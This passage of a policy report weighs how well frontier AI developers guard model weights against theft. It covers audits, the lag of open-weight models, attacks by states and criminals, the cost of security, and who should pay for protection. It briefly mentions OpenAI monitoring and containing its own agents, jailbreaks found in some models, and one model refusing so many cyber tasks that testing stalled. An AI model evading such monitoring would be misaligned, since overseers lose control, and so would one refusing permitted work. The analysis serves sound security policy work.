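| Would anyone notice? | Alerts, staff rotas and records of past incidents | Time how long staff take to stop the transfer |
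| What is exempt? | The complete list of exceptions to each control | Check that each exception has an owner and an end date |

In August 2026, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of ten controls, so an auditor who saw only the published list would learn little that the public doesn't already know.

Computers can match every access to an approval, but a person has to judge whether the reason given was good, usually by checking a sample. Suppose staff approved 1,000 requests in a year and should have refused 20 of them. An auditor who reads 50 at random has about a 35% chance of seeing none of the 20. Reading 150 cuts that chance to about 4%. An audit report should therefore state how much the auditor checked, because finding no problems in a small sample is weaker evidence than finding none in a large one.

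The auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights and shouldn't have one. They can work on the developer's premises and machines, so the evidence stays there. The finished report will still reveal the company's weak points. One solution is to write a full version for the company and its regulator, and a short public version that states the standard used, the attackers considered, the period covered and the number of serious problems still open.

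The Accord and the Illinois law will both create demand for auditors, but few people can do this work. Auditors need to understand data centres and AI systems and to think like a capable intruder, and developers want to hire the same people. Developers will also usually pay for the audit, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce that problem by choosing the auditor itself or having a second team repeat part of the work.

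## The dispute over how much risk these measures remove

An audit can show whether a control works, but people who accept its findings may still disagree about how much danger the control removes. They disagree about whether model weights are worth guarding when rivals catch up within months, and whether security that stops criminals but not states is useful. They also disagree about whether developers can afford stronger security, and who should provide it.

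### What a lead of a few months is worth

A developer can lose its advantage even if its weights are never stolen, because competitors can train their own models on its model's answers, a practice called distillation. Chinese developers have collected Claude's answers on an industrial scale, and several of them publish open-weight models that come close to the best closed ones. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in June that distillation bypasses the insider-threat programmes and cybersecurity in which US companies have invested heavily. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, thinks it is impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI, because open models are already powerful enough for many purposes, and that policy should concentrate on limiting the damage.

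Estimates of how far closed AI models lead open-weight ones vary by source. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, its Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. Eight points is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure may understate the lead.

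The essay *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. But people who run private tests may use outside hosts for open models, and a poorly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

The fullest comparison of cyber abilities is the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. On 70 short security tasks, Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute gives the simulation result less weight because it has few such simulations. The simulations also have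 no active defenders, so they don't test how the model would do against a well-protected company.

*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also rated the model equal to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but equal overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate of cyber ability for Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3.

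| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, internal tests of 2025 models | Cyber ability | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
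| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The cyber estimates use different tests, so the last row doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Progress also comes in jumps, and the UK institute warned that its result can't predict whether open models will match the one that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's July model significantly below the latest closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2, and suggests that distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, may explain the shortfall. If so, distillation transfers less capability than having the other model's weights would.

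All these lags arose without any known theft of the closed models' weights. A thief who copied the weights on release day would have no lag, and one who copied an unreleased model could have it before paying customers did. Distillation and open models shorten the time for which each model is worth protecting, but protection is still useful, mostly before the model's release and in the first months after it.

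A lead of a few months helps only if defenders use it. The Financial Times opinion piece *China’s own Mythos is coming* put China's lag at about seven months and argued that defenders who get a stronger model first can fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Results from Project Glasswing give this argument some support. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser during the first month, and about 50 partners together flagged more than 10,000 serious flaws.

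But a flaw stays dangerous until users install the fix. Suppose a software maker needs two months to write and test a fix, and most users take another three to install it. A seven-month lead would be long enough for those five months of work, but a four-month lead would not.

Epoch AI's researchers reported in October that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped. Faster updates might therefore protect users as much as a longer lead would. Zhipu had delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, but only by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

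The lead would matter more if AI began to speed up AI research, because a developer a few months ahead might then get further ahead. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* makes this argument about computing power, and reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on around eight times as much computing power as DeepSeek has in total.

How soon open-weight models match Mythos Preview will test both sides' claims. If it takes more than a year, that would be evidence against the view that protecting weights hardly matters. If it happens before the Glasswing partners have fixed most of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found, the lead will have given defenders less time than supporters of strict protection had hoped.

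### Stopping criminals but not states

Anthropic initially left targeted state attacks out of its security standard because it expected the model it was then protecting to be of little use to a state. A better reason for leaving them out is that criminals might sell stolen weights to several buyers or post them online, where nobody could contain them, while a state would probably keep its copy secret. Stopping criminals also makes it harder for a state to buy a stolen model.

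Critics think states matter most because they can both steal a leading model and make full use of it. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, told the Financial Times that OpenAI's and Anthropic's security was "well below what you need" against China (quoted in The Free Press Journal). Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that the Chinese Communist Party seems to treat hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology. The Party also buys data from vendors, for example, and intercepts data in transit. This suggests that a state blocked on one route would try another.

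Anthropic concluded in its September threat report that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals, which makes the distinction between criminals and states harder to defend. A standard that shut out most criminals in May 2025 may therefore shut out fewer now, even if every control still works. Developers can also use AI for defence, but Rescorla thinks attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time.

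Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, as saying it is quite possible that the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good". If they do, American weights are less useful to Beijing. But Stamos was warning Americans against complacency, and a Chinese developer with an equally good model could still learn from a rival's weights.

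Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If they are right, developers must accept imperfect security to keep training models. But most state operations are smaller, so improving on the present level of security could still be worthwhile.

The current controls are clearly better than none, so the practical disagreement is about which models they are good enough for. They worked fairly well for the model Anthropic adopted them for in 2025, but the critics have the better case on Mythos 5, which a state would want for cyber operations.

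A realistic test could change minds on either side. If a team with the staff and budget of RAND's standard state operation failed to steal a harmless dummy file from Anthropic's systems, critics should have more confidence in the current defences. Success within weeks would make it hard to justify postponing defences against state attackers.

### The cost in research speed

Rosen expects the measures needed to defend against states to slow developers down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) is the most detailed public account of such a slowdown. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Besides the two-week pause in some training, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved its safety research first.

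OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. A test that needs $1 million of computing would therefore cost about $1.2 million with monitoring, although the share varies a lot between jobs.

These figures are a rough guide at best. OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its own agents, and protecting weights from a state could require much more. The company also had a reason to stress its sacrifices, because the Hugging Face breach had become public a month earlier. Even so, it released Astra 16 days after the post, so the delays were not crippling.

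A developer that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that don't. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* argues that this pressure pushes safety and security aside, and notes that Anthropic cited the pressure when it weakened its commitments in 2026. Google also argues that its own protection is worth much less if other developers don't match it.

Whether strict security is worth the delay it causes depends heavily on the size of the developer's lead. Suppose it sets a developer back one month a year, and a theft would wipe out a four-month lead. If only the lead matters, the security is worthwhile when it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 25 percentage points. With a seven-month lead, a reduction of about 14 points would be enough. Nobody knows the chance of theft well enough to say whether a given measure would achieve either reduction.

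The calculation also leaves out the harm a thief could do to other people with the model. A company may bear little of that harm, but a government has to consider it, so a government can reasonably want more security than a company would choose to pay for.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want any government intervention to avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious developers. A security rule for every US developer could meet that condition within the US, but foreign rivals would still gain time to catch up. Fist and colleagues also want to extend the US lead over China to give people more time to manage the risks, and a slower US industry would make that lead harder to extend.

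AI companies are also asking Congress for an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes limiting the exemption to companies that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Cooperation could cut the cost of designing defences, but each company would still have to build them and accept that they slow research.

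The isolated prototypes that Anthropic built in 2026 could provide better evidence about how much isolation slows research. Companies will have a weak excuse for delay if the slowdown is only a few per cent. But if the prototypes halve the pace of research, even people who want strict security should doubt that a company would adopt it alone.

### Who should provide the protection

If much of the harm from a theft would fall on the public, the government has a reason to help prevent it. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. They address their proposals to the president, who can often act faster than Congress. But a later president can reverse those actions, as Trump did with Biden's order on reporting.

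Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the government to give them classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. This is the strongest part of the case, because a company can't plan well against methods that only intelligence agencies know about. IAPS (2025), the think tank where Rosen is now research director, had already urged the government to use its unique capabilities against the theft of AI models. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, makes a similar case for models still in development, which would give a thief the longest head start.

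*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, describes a compulsory system in which federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The federal requirements would give auditors the common standard that the White House Accord lacks.

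Voluntary commitments have the advantage of speed. The proposed framework gives agencies six months to publish the hazard levels, whereas OpenAI changed its rules for training and testing within weeks of the Hugging Face breach. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when few laws required it. However, a company can withdraw a commitment as easily as it made it. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its commitment to pause.

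Advocates of openness object that both approaches leave very few organizations in control of the strongest models. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* cites Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who argues that open models spread AI to more companies, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who thinks AI's economic value should reach beyond the few companies that build the models. Huang has a commercial interest in wider adoption, since Nvidia sells the chips that the additional companies would need.

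In *Locked Down*, Leicht also worries about concentrated power, but he takes the security risks seriously and expects governments to take control of leading AI because of them. He fears that blindly trusting governments would put that AI under intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees", and he wants security measures that also distribute some of the power. The government never published the letter that took Fable 5 offline for 18 days, which supports his concern.

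Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. The UK institute notes that some safety research needs access to a model's weights, which open release provides. But a developer can keep its weights secret and still publish a summary of audits of how well it protects them.

Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July breach, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, defends openness by arguing that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An open model can run on a company's own machines, so sensitive material never leaves them. Sherman (2026) observed in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese open model was helping an American company against American closed ones.

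Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the benefit, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, but a hospital can't. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused no offensive cyber tasks and no biology tasks with possible harmful uses, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. Some closed models also have weak safeguards. Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google, but those companies can still fix the models they host.

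One successful defence shows that open models can help defenders, but not that they help defenders more than attackers. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, offers a possible compromise. He wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models so that China doesn't dominate the field. American companies could publish these models while keeping their newest ones closed, as long as the published models couldn't do serious harm even with their safeguards removed.

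Delangue's side should reconsider if investigators trace a major attack to an open-weight model after closed models had refused to help with it. Papadatos should reconsider if hospitals that use open models for defence suffer clearly fewer break-ins than similar hospitals that don't. Supporters of government-led protection should reconsider if officials leak a model in their care, or use their access to punish a company they dislike. Evidence on voluntary commitments may come sooner, because the Accord's six signatories are due to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. If those standards leave out the theft of weights, as the Accord's milestones do, Neuberger's argument for compulsory rules will be much harder to answer.
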